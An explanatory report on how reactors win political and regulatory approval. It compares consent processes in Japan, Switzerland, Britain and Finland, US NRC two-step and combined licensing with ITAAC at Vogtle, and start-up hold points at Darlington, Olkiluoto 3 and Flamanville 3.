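The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa station in Niigata prefecture shows how much an unwritten requirement for political consent can delay a reactor. Japan's nuclear regulator completed its main safety review of two reactors there in 2017, but the governor did not announce his approval until November 2025. The prefectural assembly backed him in December. The regulator caused part of the delay by barring the station from operating for more than two years over security failures. Earlier in 2025 the assembly had rejected a petition for a prefectural referendum, so residents had a say only through their representatives.

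Custom does not settle some questions, such as who counts as local. A 2018 agreement on the Tokai No. 2 station gave five surrounding municipalities a say alongside the host village. An accident could affect all of them, but each added party can also refuse, and the surrounding towns usually receive less of the tax revenue and employment than the host.

### National decisions in Switzerland and Britain

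Swiss voters can decide whether a new nuclear facility gets the general licence it needs. This licence fixes the facility's site, purpose and main features before the company seeks a construction licence. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, grants the general licence, and parliament must approve it. If 50,000 citizens sign a petition within 100 days, parliament's approval goes to a national referendum.

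Switzerland chose to require this consent nationally rather than locally. Voters in the canton of Nidwalden blocked plans for a waste repository at Wellenberg in 1995 and 2002. The Nuclear Energy Act of 2003 then removed the cantons' power to veto such projects, but required the authorities to involve the host canton in preparing the decision.

No new Swiss reactor has passed this stage. Power companies applied in 2008 for general licences for three replacement reactors, but the government suspended the applications within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In 2017 voters approved an energy law that has banned general licences for new nuclear power plants since 2018. The Federal Council sent parliament a bill to lift the ban in August 2025. The bill would restore only the right to apply, and opponents could still seek a referendum on any licence that followed.

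In Britain, ministers make the decision in two parts. The first is justification, in which the Secretary of State decides whether the benefits of a class or type of practice outweigh the harm to health from its radiation. In practice, ministers make one justification decision for each reactor design. Their 2010 decision to justify the EPR covered both Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C.

The second part is development consent for a particular project on a particular site. Planning inspectors examine the application and make a recommendation, but the Secretary of State decides. For Sizewell C, the inspectors could not recommend consent unless the company resolved how it would get a permanent water supply. The Secretary of State granted consent anyway in July 2022. Local councils in England can submit evidence on a project's effects but have no veto. The Scottish Government has an effective veto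 because it controls the planning and energy consents a station in Scotland would need, and it has long opposed new nuclear stations.

British policy has been moving towards giving developers more freedom. A 2025 draft national policy statement proposed letting them suggest sites beyond the eight listed in earlier policy. Neither ministerial decision replaces ONR's licence, and a company can pursue all three at once.

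### The case for asking early

Seeking political consent early reduces the money a company can expect to waste if the country refuses. Suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance that a country will reject a proposed reactor. The expected waste is €10 million if it decides after the company has spent €40 million on studies, but €1.5 billion if it decides after the company has spent €6 billion on construction. In reality a parliament, like a regulator, would be less likely to refuse a finished plant, so the expected waste from a late decision would be lower than €1.5 billion, but parliament would also have less of a choice.

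Finland's refusals support the argument. When Parliament refused consent in 1993 and the government refused it for Loviisa 3 in 2010, the companies lost their preparatory work but had no half-built reactor to write off. The 1993 refusal also did little lasting harm to the industry, which won consent for a new reactor nine years later.

Legitimacy is harder to measure. A vote gives opponents a hearing and relieves the regulator of some of the burden of deciding whether nuclear power is a good idea, but a rushed vote may do neither. After Parliament's approvals in 2010, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament complained that the government had pressed members into a quick decision before the summer and limited their access to specialist advice. The group opposes nuclear power and had just lost, so its account should be discounted somewhat. Still, a parliament that cannot amend a proposal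 can contribute little besides careful scrutiny, which takes time.

### The case against

An early decision is based on little information. The members of parliament who approved Olkiluoto 3 in 2002 could not know that it would take two decades to finish, and they could not have learned this from a preliminary safety assessment. Waiting for a detailed design would help, but somebody would have to pay for the design without knowing whether the project would be approved, which is the problem early consent was meant to solve.

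Political approval may also be withdrawn before the reactor is finished. A large reactor can take 15 years from first approval to operation, long enough for four elections. If each election had a 10 percent chance of producing a government that stopped the project, the chance of the project surviving all four would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Lenders charge for that risk, and a country can reduce it by making the first approval binding on everything except safety, though this prevents later voters from correcting a mistake.

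Finland took a middle course by putting a time limit on its approvals. This can reopen the decision to approve a reactor, as happened with Olkiluoto 4. TVO asked for an extension, partly because Olkiluoto 3 was so late, but a different cabinet from the one that had approved Olkiluoto 4 in 2010 refused it. From TVO's side, the refusal looked like a political change of mind. But a government has fair reason to reconsider when a company cannot apply for a construction licence within five years.

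### Hanhikivi, approved twice and never built

Finland's Parliament approved Fennovoima's reactor project in 2010, before the company had chosen between two northern municipalities or settled on a supplier. Fennovoima later picked the Hanhikivi peninsula in Pyhäjoki. Its largest shareholder, the German utility E.ON, then withdrew, and Fennovoima turned to Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, whose reactor was not among the options in the original application.

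The change was too large for the old approval to cover, so the government issued a supplementary decision and Parliament voted again in December 2014. Reuters' *Finland parliament approves Russian-supplied nuclear plant* (2014) reported that Parliament approved the project by 115 votes to 74, although the European Union had called on its members to curb energy deals with Russia because of the Ukraine crisis. Industrial Info's *Finland Green Lights Hanhikivi Nuclear Project* reported that Parliament also adopted a statement that the government should consider a general revision of the Nuclear Energy Act.

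Fennovoima applied for a construction licence in 2015. Years later, STUK was still waiting for much of the design documentation it needed. In May 2022, Fennovoima cancelled the contract, citing delays and the risks created by Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and withdrew its application.

The slow documentation fits the complaint about too little information, since Parliament had no good way to tell in 2014 whether the supplier could satisfy STUK. The complaint does not apply to the Russian risk, because members had the main facts when a majority accepted that risk, though it turned out badly. Weighing political questions like this is the reason for giving a parliament the decision.

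The second vote did at least draw public attention to the change of supplier. Under the 2026 Act, where the decision is more general and parliament does not vote on it, a similar change might get much less attention. But it was the later technical review that limited the damage. Fennovoima and its owners lost hundreds of millions of euros on preparation, and they had not started building the reactor because STUK had never been able to complete its review.

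## Licensing a US reactor in two steps or one

A reactor's design is often incomplete when the regulator needs to review it, as at Hanhikivi. American law allows two approaches. A company can get permission to build based on a preliminary design and apply later for permission to operate, or it can finish most of the design first and get a single licence to build and operate.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out these routes in numbered parts of its regulations. Part 50, the two-step route, dates from 1956, and Part 52, which introduced the single licence, dates from 1989, according to NRC (2026). Part 53, which offers both routes, followed in 2026.

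### Two steps under Part 50

The applicant first submits a preliminary safety analysis report. Before issuing a construction permit, the NRC must find that the application describes the main features of the design, that the missing technical detail can reasonably wait, and that the applicant has a research programme for any safety feature that still needs research. The NRC must also have reasonable assurance that the applicant can build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public. The permit doesn't approve the safety of any particular design feature unless the applicant asks for that approval.

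The company then completes the design while it builds. It applies for an operating licence with a final safety analysis report, and the NRC judges both the finished design and the construction. The NRC can still refuse the licence, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 1961.

The builder bears most of the risk of a late change. If the final analysis shows that a cooling pipe already behind a concrete wall is too narrow, the company pays to open the wall and replace the pipe. The public bears some risk too, because the NRC then faces the late decision that early British hold points are meant to prevent.

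The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. At the hearing, the NRC's commissioners question the applicant and the agency's staff about the review. The NRC redesigned the hearing to give the public an earlier view of the safety and environmental reviews, and planned to use the new format for the first time on 13 August 2026, for a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee.

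Anyone who wants to contest an application must raise a specific dispute, called a contention, and show that the project could affect them. At the operating licence stage, the NRC holds a hearing only if someone meets those conditions. Two-step licensing gives opponents two chances to challenge a design, and the second may come when the plant is nearly complete. Under a rule the NRC finalised in October 2026, contested hearings will start as soon as practicable after a contention qualifies, without waiting for staff to finish their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

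### One licence under Part 52

Under Part 52, the NRC settles the design and the site before construction and issues a combined licence to build and run the reactor. A company can get parts of the decision in advance. An early site permit resolves most questions about the location, and a design certification approves a standard design for use at many sites. Southern Nuclear, which operates the Vogtle station in Georgia, used both for two new reactors there, Units 3 and 4. The reactors use Westinghouse's AP1000 design, and the NRC issued their combined licences in February 2012.

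Congress required the NRC to write into each combined licence the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must perform, and the acceptance criteria that the results must meet. The industry calls these ITAAC. By law, meeting the criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the finished plant matches its licence and the NRC's rules.

The word "sufficient" limits the NRC. At the end of construction, the NRC decides whether the plant meets criteria it wrote years earlier, and it can't withhold its finding because it would now prefer a better design. If the criteria omit something important, the NRC has to use other powers, such as ordering a design change, which the law allows only on restricted grounds. The NRC has much more freedom when deciding whether to grant a Part 50 operating licence.

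The public's main opportunity to contest a reactor comes before the NRC issues the combined licence. The NRC must hold a hearing at that stage, and people can contest the site and the design, except for matters that an earlier permit or certification has resolved. A second, narrower opportunity comes shortly before fuel loading. The NRC must publish a notice at least 180 days before the scheduled loading date, and people then have 60 days to ask for a hearing. They must show, with evidence, that the plant has not met or will not meet one of the criteria, and that this would matter for safety. Even if the NRC grants a hearing, it may allow the reactor to run while the hearing continues.

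The company must list every ITAAC still incomplete 225 days before fuel loading and explain how it will complete each one, to help people decide whether to ask for a hearing. The arrangement is reasonable if the earlier hearing gave people a real chance to object, but a resident who moved to the area during a decade of construction never had that chance.

### One ITAAC, from wording to finding

Each ITAAC consists of a design commitment, the work that will check it, and the result that counts as a pass. An AP1000 has four separate sets of safety-grade electrical equipment, called divisions, so that a fire in one should leave others working. One ITAAC commits the builder to keeping the divisions' cables apart from each other and from ordinary cables. To check this, the company inspects the installed trays and conduits that carry the cables. In most areas of the plant, they need at least 5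 feet of vertical and 3 feet of horizontal separation to pass. Smaller gaps are acceptable for low-voltage cables, or where enclosures, barriers or an analysis justify them.

Southern Nuclear had trouble meeting this requirement at Unit 3. In 2021 an NRC special inspection team found safety-related cables too close to other cables and faulted the company for not identifying and correcting the problems promptly. That November the NRC rated two findings "white", its term for low to moderate safety significance, and increased its oversight. The company had to correct the installation before the reactor could start.

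Once an ITAAC is complete, the company sends the NRC a closure notice. The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, in which staff justified their decision on Unit 4, explains how they handled these notices. Each notice had to repeat the ITAAC word for word, summarise how the company did the work, and show that the result met the whole criterion. Staff rejected any notice with too little information, and they would not accept one while an inspection finding that affected the criterion remained open.

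The staff reviewed every notice but did not independently verify the work as part of those reviews. Inspectors separately verified the work for a sample of ITAAC and compared some notices with the company's underlying records. Defects like those at Unit 3 show why the inspections are necessary, since a reviewer who compares a company's account with its licence does not see installed equipment such as cable trays.

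The basis for closing an ITAAC can also change later, for example if an electrician adds a cable to a tray that had passed. If new information materially alters that basis, the company must notify the NRC and demonstrate that the plant still meets the criterion. The company had to submit such notices for four of Unit 4's ITAAC.

When everything is complete, the company sends a final letter and the NRC makes a single finding under section 52.103(g) of its regulations. The finding for Unit 3 came on 3 August 2022 and covered 398 ITAAC. NRC (2022) described Unit 3 as the first reactor to reach this point under a combined licence. For Unit 4, Southern Nuclear sent the letter on 20 July 2023 and the finding took effect on 28 July (NRC, *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4*, 2023). It covered 364 ITAAC. The NRC could decide in eight days because its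 staff had been closing ITAAC throughout construction.

The finding allows the company to load fuel and operate the reactor, but only under the other terms of its licence. *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)* (Veil, 2022) reminded the commissioners that the finding does not verify compliance with the technical specifications, which set the limits for running the plant, or with other licence conditions. Southern Nuclear had to comply with those before loading fuel. After the finding, the ITAAC are no longer requirements, and the ordinary rules on changing a plant apply.

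### The cost of fixing the design early

A combined licence protects the builder if the regulator changes its mind, but it also limits the builder's freedom to change the design. The AP1000's certification sorts design information into tiers. Tier 1 contains the main design commitments and the ITAAC, and a company generally needs a licence amendment and an exemption to depart from it. Tier 2 contains supporting detail, much of which the company can change without the regulator's approval if the change meets a set of safety criteria.

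This caused trouble at Vogtle almost immediately. In 2012, the steel reinforcing bars for Unit 3's foundation differed from the licensed design, and Southern Nuclear needed a licence amendment before it poured the concrete in March 2013. By the time Unit 4 was complete, its licence had reached amendment 189.

That figure overstates how often the design had to change, because some of the amendments only revised the ITAAC. Unit 4's licence began with 869 ITAAC, of which 818 came from the standard design and 51 were specific to the unit. Southern Nuclear asked the NRC to merge some and remove duplicates, which helped to reduce the total to 364. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the NRC abandoned more than half of its checks.

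Still, many amendments did concern the plant, and some probably did little for safety. The NRC now suggests that some of Vogtle's requests to change Tier 1 "may not have been important to safety", as quoted in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Southern Nuclear could reduce the delay by asking the NRC whether it objected to work continuing while it considered an amendment. If the NRC did not object, the company could build at its own risk, much as under Part 50.

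### Why developers went back to two steps

The NRC issued construction permits for three advanced reactor projects in 2026. The first went to TerraPower's Natrium project in Kemmerer, Wyoming, for a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. It was the NRC's first construction permit for a commercial power reactor not cooled by ordinary water, according to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026).

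The second was for Clinch River, where the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, plans to build a 300-megawatt boiling water reactor called the BWRX-300. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, completed its safety review in early June. NRC staff then recommended the permit in their safety evaluation, as Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026) reported. NRC (2026) announced the commission's approval, 14 months after the review began.

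The third was for Long Mott, a project on the Texas coast owned by a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow. According to Power Magazine, it will have four gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors on the site of a Dow chemical works, with a combined electrical output of 320 megawatts. NRC (2026) called the permit the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years.

All three designs are new, and builders have little or no experience with them. A combined licence would have required their developers to settle far more of the engineering before construction, then seek approval for many of the changes a first project tends to need. A construction permit lets them start with a preliminary design and correct it as suppliers and builders learn what works. It also helps with finance, because investors can pay for a permit application first and commit money to the final design once the NRC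 has found no fundamental objection.

But the developers have postponed the harder decision, which is whether their reactors may operate. TVA can build while it applies for the separate operating licence, as Utility Dive explained, and the NRC could still require changes to parts already built. None of the three has an operating licence, so their permits are evidence that the first step works for a new design, but not much evidence about the second. The two steps can be decades apart. TVA's Watts Bar 2 reactor received its construction permit in 1973 but did not receive its operating licence until 2015, largely because TVA stopped building it for more than two decades.

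The NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors, and only the two at Vogtle have been finished. This is weaker evidence against the combined licence than it seems, because cheap natural gas and rising construction costs explain most of the cancellations, and two separate licences would not have changed either.

### What Part 53 keeps

Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists construction permits, operating licences and combined licences among the permissions Part 53 offers, so a developer can still choose one step or two. It also lists early site permits, as well as limited work authorisations that allow some construction before the main licence.

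Part 53 mainly changes the technical standards. The NRC wrote Part 50 around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of sodium-cooled or gas-cooled reactors often had to request exemptions from requirements that made no sense for their designs. Part 53 sets broader safety goals, and the applicant uses a risk analysis to show how its design meets them.

Part 53 also moves some hold points. A manufacturer may load fuel into a reactor at the factory and transport it to the site if it takes measures to prevent criticality. An applicant without full financing may get a licence on the condition that it later proves it has the money. Fewer kinds of site work count as construction, so a company can build more of the plant to ordinary commercial standards.

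### Building before the licence

The NRC proposed going further in July 2026. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would narrow the definition of construction under all three parts. Developers would need prior permission only for structures and equipment whose construction could impair their safety functions. They could install the rest, perhaps including a turbine, before getting any licence and without an environmental review by the NRC.

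The NRC reasons that if none of its quality requirements apply to how a company builds something, it has nothing to approve at that stage, and it can still impose operating requirements later. This reasoning is convincing for a turbine far from the reactor but weaker for borderline equipment, because the applicant would decide which equipment the requirements cover. The NRC encourages companies to discuss their equipment lists with its staff beforehand but would not require this.

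The proposal would also create a general licence, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. It would allow construction to begin when the NRC dockets an application, meaning that it accepts it for review. The licence could cover almost everything built on the site except the reactor vessel, the coolant system, and the associated systems that control the reaction and remove heat. That is broader than the description in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), which called it permission for work that is not significant to safety. The proposed text is also narrower than that description, because the licence would apply only to a repeat of a design that the NRC had already approved for reuse and that a company had already built and received permission to operate.

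The site would also have to fall within the range of conditions that the NRC had approved for the design, and the builder would need a plan to repair any environmental damage. The builder would do all the work at its own risk, and the work would have no bearing on whether the NRC issued the full licence. The money already spent could make it hard for the NRC to keep its decision independent of the work. This is less of a concern for a repeated design, because the NRC is much less likely to find a serious flaw after approving and inspecting the same design elsewhere.

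Public comments on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026, but it was not yet final in late October. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had said in July that the commissioners should review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on 28 October that a different rule, on using test data from government reactor projects, was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under a 2025 presidential order.

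### New designs and repeated ones

The choice between one licence and two depends mostly on how much of the design is finished. Suppose that a builder seeking a combined licence for a new design would lose $300 million to delay while completing the design, and would then need 150 amendments at $1 million each. Two licences would avoid both costs, but the second review would cost $100 million. The chance of the NRC raising a late objection that costs $2 billion to fix would also be 10 percent, compared with 1 percent under a combined licence. For a repeated design, the engineering is already complete and a combined licence needs only 10 amendments. The chance of a late objection falls to 2 percent under two licences and stays at 1 percent under a combined licence.

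| Expected cost, $ million | New design, one licence | New design, two licences | Repeat, one licence | Repeat, two licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the design first | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amendments | 150 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Second review | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Late objection | 20 | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | **470** | **300** | **30** | **140** |

With these invented figures, two licences are cheaper for the new design and one combined licence is much cheaper for the repeat. The combined licence would also be cheaper for the new design if the chance of a late objection were above 18.5 percent, so a developer with doubts about an unusual safety feature should settle them before building, whichever route it takes.

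A company could build its first reactor in two steps and later copies under combined licences. The July proposal would make this easier by letting the NRC declare, when it licenses a plant under Part 50, that the generic parts of the design are settled for later plants too, which the NRC calls generic finality. People living near a later plant generally could not contest those parts when its application arrived, so anyone who expected such a plant nearby could ask to join the first plant's hearing, even if they lived far from the first plant. But many of the people eventually affected would not know at the time of that hearing that anyone would ever propose a reactor near their homes.

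## Moving a reactor from fuel loading to full power

A new reactor takes months to go from fuel loading to full power, partly because each increase in power allows tests that were impossible before. Canada, Finland and France each require several permissions along the way. At Vogtle, the operator needed no further agreement from the NRC after the NRC made its 52.103(g) finding.

### What each step can reveal

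Before loading fuel into a pressurised water reactor, engineers use heat from the coolant pumps to bring the cooling system close to its working temperature and see how the hot pipes expand and vibrate. At Olkiluoto 3, these hot functional tests revealed strong vibration in the surge line, a pipe between the cooling circuit and the tank that controls its pressure. *STUK's views on operating experiences from construction and commissioning phases of Olkiluoto* (Routamo, 2023) reports that the vibration led to further analyses, tests and modifications at every reactor of the same design, the EPR. Because the core was still empty, workers could examine the pipe without exposure to radiation from the reactor.

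Once fuel is in the core, operators may damage it or accidentally make the core critical. Engineers watch for accidental criticality by counting neutrons. In a core with a steady neutron source and a multiplication factor of *k*, the count is proportional to 1/(1 − *k*). It is 10 times what the source alone would give when *k* is 0.9, 20 times at 0.95 and 100 times at 0.99. Engineers plot the inverse of the count, which falls towards zero as *k* approaches 1, and extend the line to predict when the reactor will become critical. In its guidance on commissioning, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which regulates Canada's reactors, advises operators to stop loading fuel if the measurements depart from the predictions, and to make smaller and smaller adjustments as criticality approaches.

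A critical reactor allows engineers to measure how strongly each control rod absorbs neutrons and how the chain reaction responds as the coolant warms. At this stage the main danger is a sudden surge in the reaction. There is still little residual heat to remove. A common approximation for it is:

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the residual heat, P₀ is the power before shutdown, T is the length of the run and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. For a reactor rated at 3,000 megawatts of heat, it gives these figures:

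| Run before shutdown | Residual heat one hour later |
|---|---|
| 1 percent power for a day | 0.2 megawatts |
| 35 percent power for two weeks | 9 megawatts |
| Full power for a year | 32 megawatts |

Operators would therefore have much longer to deal with a cooling failure after a day at 1 percent power. But they can only learn some things at higher power, such as how the plant behaves when its turbine suddenly stops. According to TVO's *OL3 EPR’s electricity production starts in the first half of February*, the tests at Olkiluoto 3 included deliberate reactor trips, or rapid shutdowns. TVO also tested whether the station could disconnect from the grid and power only its own equipment.

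### Canada's four hold points

Canadian operators need permission to load fuel, to remove the guaranteed shutdown state, to exceed 1 percent of full power and to exceed 35 percent. In a guaranteed shutdown state, the reactor cannot become critical even if equipment fails or someone makes a mistake. Operators can achieve this by dissolving a large amount of neutron-absorbing material in the heavy water that surrounds the fuel channels.

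These four hold points apply to refurbished reactors as well as new ones. Refurbishment means replacing a reactor's main components so it can run for several more decades. According to CNSC's *Regulatory hold points for facility refurbishments*, CNSC staff and the operator, Ontario Power Generation (OPG), agreed on a protocol for each refurbished unit at the Darlington station in Ontario, listing what OPG had to deliver and when.

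The evidence builds up from individual tests. The team in charge of commissioning certifies each test and states any departure from the procedure. It then certifies the whole phase and lists the remaining deficiencies. At each hold point, OPG sends the regulator a completion assurance document with its request. Under the guidance, the request should confirm that:

- OPG has completed the work tied to that phase.
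- The systems needed for the next phase are available.
- Staff have checked the operating procedures in practice.
- Staff have the required training and qualifications.
- OPG has addressed any faults and unexpected results.

CNSC staff assess the request, drawing on months of site inspections and technical reviews by specialists in Ottawa. According to CNSC's *How regulatory hold points contribute to the safe and successful restart*, they make a recommendation to the Executive Vice-President and Chief Regulatory Operations Officer. That official decides whether to release the hold point.

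### Darlington Units 3 and 4

Ramzi Jammal held that post throughout the Darlington restarts. On 24 November 2022, OPG asked to load fuel into Unit 3. Staff completed their assessment on 27 November, and Jammal gave consent the next day in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1* (Jammal, 2022).

The next step took almost six months. On 16 May 2023, OPG asked to remove the guaranteed shutdown state, and Jammal consented on 20 May in the *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 2* (Jammal, 2023). The later hold points followed quickly. On 15 June, OPG asked to exceed 1 percent of full power, and Jammal consented on 19 June in the *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 3* (Jammal, 2023).

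OPG made its last request, to exceed 35 percent of full power, on 6 July. Jammal (2023) agreed two days later in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 4*, although two of the reactor's fuel channels had the wrong orifices, the parts that restrict coolant flow into each channel. Unit 3 reconnected to the grid on 18 July, according to OPG's *Darlington Refurbishment Report*.

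Unit 4 was the last of the four reactors to return. Jammal allowed fuel loading on 28 August 2025, six days after the request, in the *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1* (Jammal, 2025). He released the second hold point on 19 January 2026 in the *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 2* (Jammal, 2026). OPG's project team formally handed the reactor back to its operations staff at this point, according to OPG's *Darlington NGS Community Advisory Council* (2026). This was also the fifth hold point in OPG's own, longer restart series.

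The third release, on 16 February, came with a complaint about unfinished work. OPG had sent CNSC staff several requests to defer groups of items, the last only the day before. Staff accepted that the delays would not appreciably increase the risk. But many of the items now had deadlines after the fourth and last regulatory hold point, so CNSC's *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 3* (2026) asked OPG to report when it finished them and to give firm dates for anything left until after the refurbishment. A regulator can't use a hold point to enforce work that has been postponed until after it, so it has to track that work in some other way.

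Jammal released the last hold point on 7 March, three days after OPG's request, in the *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 4* (Jammal, 2026). According to World Nuclear News' *Darlington 4 back in service, completing refurb project*, the reactor returned to the grid at full power that month, after a 968-day refurbishment. The regulator took a total of 15 days to answer the four requests.

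### Olkiluoto 3

The Finnish government granted Olkiluoto 3 an operating licence in March 2019, but TVO still needed STUK's authorisation to move from one phase of commissioning to the next, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel loading under way at Finnish EPR*. STUK permitted fuel loading on 26 March 2021, and TVO began the next day. TVO's *The fuel loading of the OL3 plant unit started* (2021) gave October 2021 as the expected start of electricity production and February 2022 as the expected start of regular production.

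The reactor did not become critical until 21 December. Before then, TVO continued maintenance and finishing work, repeated the hot functional tests with fuel in the core, and retested systems it had modified. STUK gave permission for criticality on 16 December, about a week after TVO applied, but still had to confirm that TVO had dealt with certain open issues before the reactor started. NucNet reported that TVO needed further permissions to exceed 5, 30 and 60 percent of full power.

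TVO first connected Olkiluoto 3 to the grid on 12 March 2022, with the reactor at about 27 percent power (*The Olkiluoto 3 EPR plant unit’s electricity production has started*, TVO, 2022). In May, inspectors found that material from the steam guide plates had come loose and entered the turbine's steam reheater. The plant reached full power on 30 September, according to its builder, Framatome (2022).

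In October, workers doing maintenance found that all four feedwater pumps, which send water to the steam generators, had cracks in their impellers, the rotating parts that drive the water. TVO said the cracks did not affect nuclear safety and that it did not yet know their cause, according to World Nuclear News' *Cracks found in all four OL3 feedwater pumps*. After further investigation, TVO continued the full-power tests with two cracked impellers and two spares. It later fitted sturdier impellers in all four pumps, as NEI Magazine reported.

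Regular production began on 16 April 2023, after about 3,300 tests, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish EPR enters regular electricity production*. That was 14 months later than TVO had expected when it loaded the fuel. The faults in the reheater and the pumps caused much of the delay after the plant joined the grid. Both were on the turbine side, so requiring another permission from a nuclear regulator would probably not have revealed them sooner.

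### Flamanville 3

France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, used a similar sequence for the EPR at Flamanville, in Normandy. It authorised commissioning, including fuel loading, on 7 May 2024. The operator, EDF, then needed ASN's agreement before first criticality, before exceeding 25 percent of full power, and again before exceeding 80 percent.

| | Olkiluoto 3 | Flamanville 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to load fuel | 26 March 2021 | 7 May 2024 |
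| Fuel loading begins | 27 March 2021 | 8 May 2024 |
| Permission for criticality | 16 December 2021 | 2 September 2024 |
| First criticality | 21 December 2021 | 3 September 2024 |
| Grid connection | 12 March 2022 | 21 December 2024 |
| First full power | 30 September 2022 | 14 December 2025 |
| Fuel loading to full power | 552 days | 585 days |

Flamanville 3 took 118 days to go from fuel loading to criticality and another 467 to reach full power, compared with 269 and 283 at Olkiluoto. The Flamanville reactor shut down automatically the day after it first became critical, because staff had set up part of the plant incorrectly. It was also shut down from June to October 2025 while EDF repaired leaking valves that protect the cooling circuit from excess pressure.

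### Vogtle without further permissions

Georgia Power, the plant's largest owner, announced in *Vogtle Unit 4 has received the 103(g) finding* that Southern Nuclear needed no further NRC findings to load fuel or begin the start-up sequence. The licence conditions still required Southern Nuclear to start up in stages. It had to complete the tests up to criticality, confirm that the results were acceptable and notify the NRC before raising power to as much as 5 percent, then do the same with the low-power tests before going higher. These were notify-and-proceed gates, although the NRC could still have used its ordinary powers to intervene.

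Vogtle Unit 3 took about seven and a half months to go from fuel loading to full power. At Darlington Unit 3, a little over seven months passed between permission to load fuel and permission to exceed 35 percent power. The comparison is rough because Darlington was an existing station with experienced staff, but it suggests that four permissions don't necessarily make a start-up slow, at least where the regulator answers within days. Unit 3 at the Bruce station, also in Ontario, passed the same four hold points in less than four months in 2026.

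### How many plateaus to set

A plateau is a power level at which the operator pauses to test. Suppose a hidden fault appears only above a certain power level, which is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 100 percent, and engineers discover it at the next plateau. With *n* evenly spaced plateaus, the reactor will pass that level by an average of 50/*n* percentage points before they discover the fault. The average is 25 points with two plateaus, 12.5 with four and 6.25 with eight, so each extra plateau helps less than the one before.

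Engineers choose power plateaus at levels where new tests become possible, so the plateaus are not evenly spaced. According to CNSC's *Status Report on Power Reactors* (2026), Darlington Unit 4 was at 30 percent power in late February 2026, and its turbine had by then run at 1,800 revolutions per minute. The 35 percent hold point therefore gave the regulator a chance to see how the turbine had performed before power rose much further.

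Not every plateau needs a regulator's permission. TVO planned tests at 80 percent but needed no separate permission to go beyond that level. In Canada, the regulator can approve the power intervals for high-power testing in advance and set hold points at only a few of them. Requiring permission is useful because someone outside the company, with no stake in the schedule, has to be satisfied with the results.

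The hold point before criticality deserves particular care because the chain reaction makes the plant radioactive. Even low-power running therefore adds to the cost of abandoning a plant. This happened at Shoreham in New York, which received its licence for low-power testing while its future was still in dispute.

### Who should release a hold point

The members of Canada's Commission decide major licensing questions, usually after public hearings. They set the four hold points at Darlington but gave Jammal the authority to release them. Units 3 and 4 needed eight releases in total, and Jammal signed three on a Saturday. A board that had to give public notice and assemble its members could hardly have acted as quickly.

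Delegation suits decisions whose criteria are already settled and whose work staff have followed closely. For the second hold point at Darlington Unit 2, in 2020, staff wrote their main assessment eight days before OPG formally applied. A quick release can therefore reflect months of earlier work, but it may also reflect pressure from an operator whose finished reactor is idle. The official with delegated authority leads the staff who make the assessment, and the licence does not require anyone else to agree. ONR, by contrast, brings in two more inspectors for exceptional decisions.

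A board is more useful for deciding whether an operator should be allowed to miss the criteria than for checking whether it has met them. Jammal drew roughly this distinction in the final letter for Unit 3. OPG would need the Commission's approval to keep operating if it failed to resolve the problem with the two fuel channels by the deadline.

### Running with a known defect

OPG had shown that, with certain precautions, Unit 3 could run safely at full power despite having the wrong orifices. Its initial measures covered operation up to the equivalent of 80 days at full power, while it worked on a longer-term solution. Keeping the reactor at 35 percent power until that solution was ready would have meant generating much less electricity for little benefit, if OPG's analysis was right.

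The condition on Unit 2 was stricter. Some instruments that measured the flow of emergency cooling water were inaccurate when OPG asked to start the reactor. Jammal (2020), in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 2*, agreed to the start but required OPG to correct them before the main coolant reached 90°C or return the reactor to guaranteed shutdown. This was easy to enforce because the temperature was easy to check and OPG would have lost little by going back. A deadline after months of profitable operation is harder to enforce because by then the operator and its customers depend on the plant.

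Flamanville 3 had a more serious defect. In 2015 ASN disclosed that steel in the bottom of the reactor vessel and in its head, the removable lid, contained too much carbon in places, which made it less resistant to cracking. After further tests, ASN concluded that the vessel was strong enough for service if EDF inspected it regularly. EDF could inspect the bottom, but ASN was not convinced that EDF could inspect the head, so in 2018 ASN allowed EDF to use the head only until the end of 2024.

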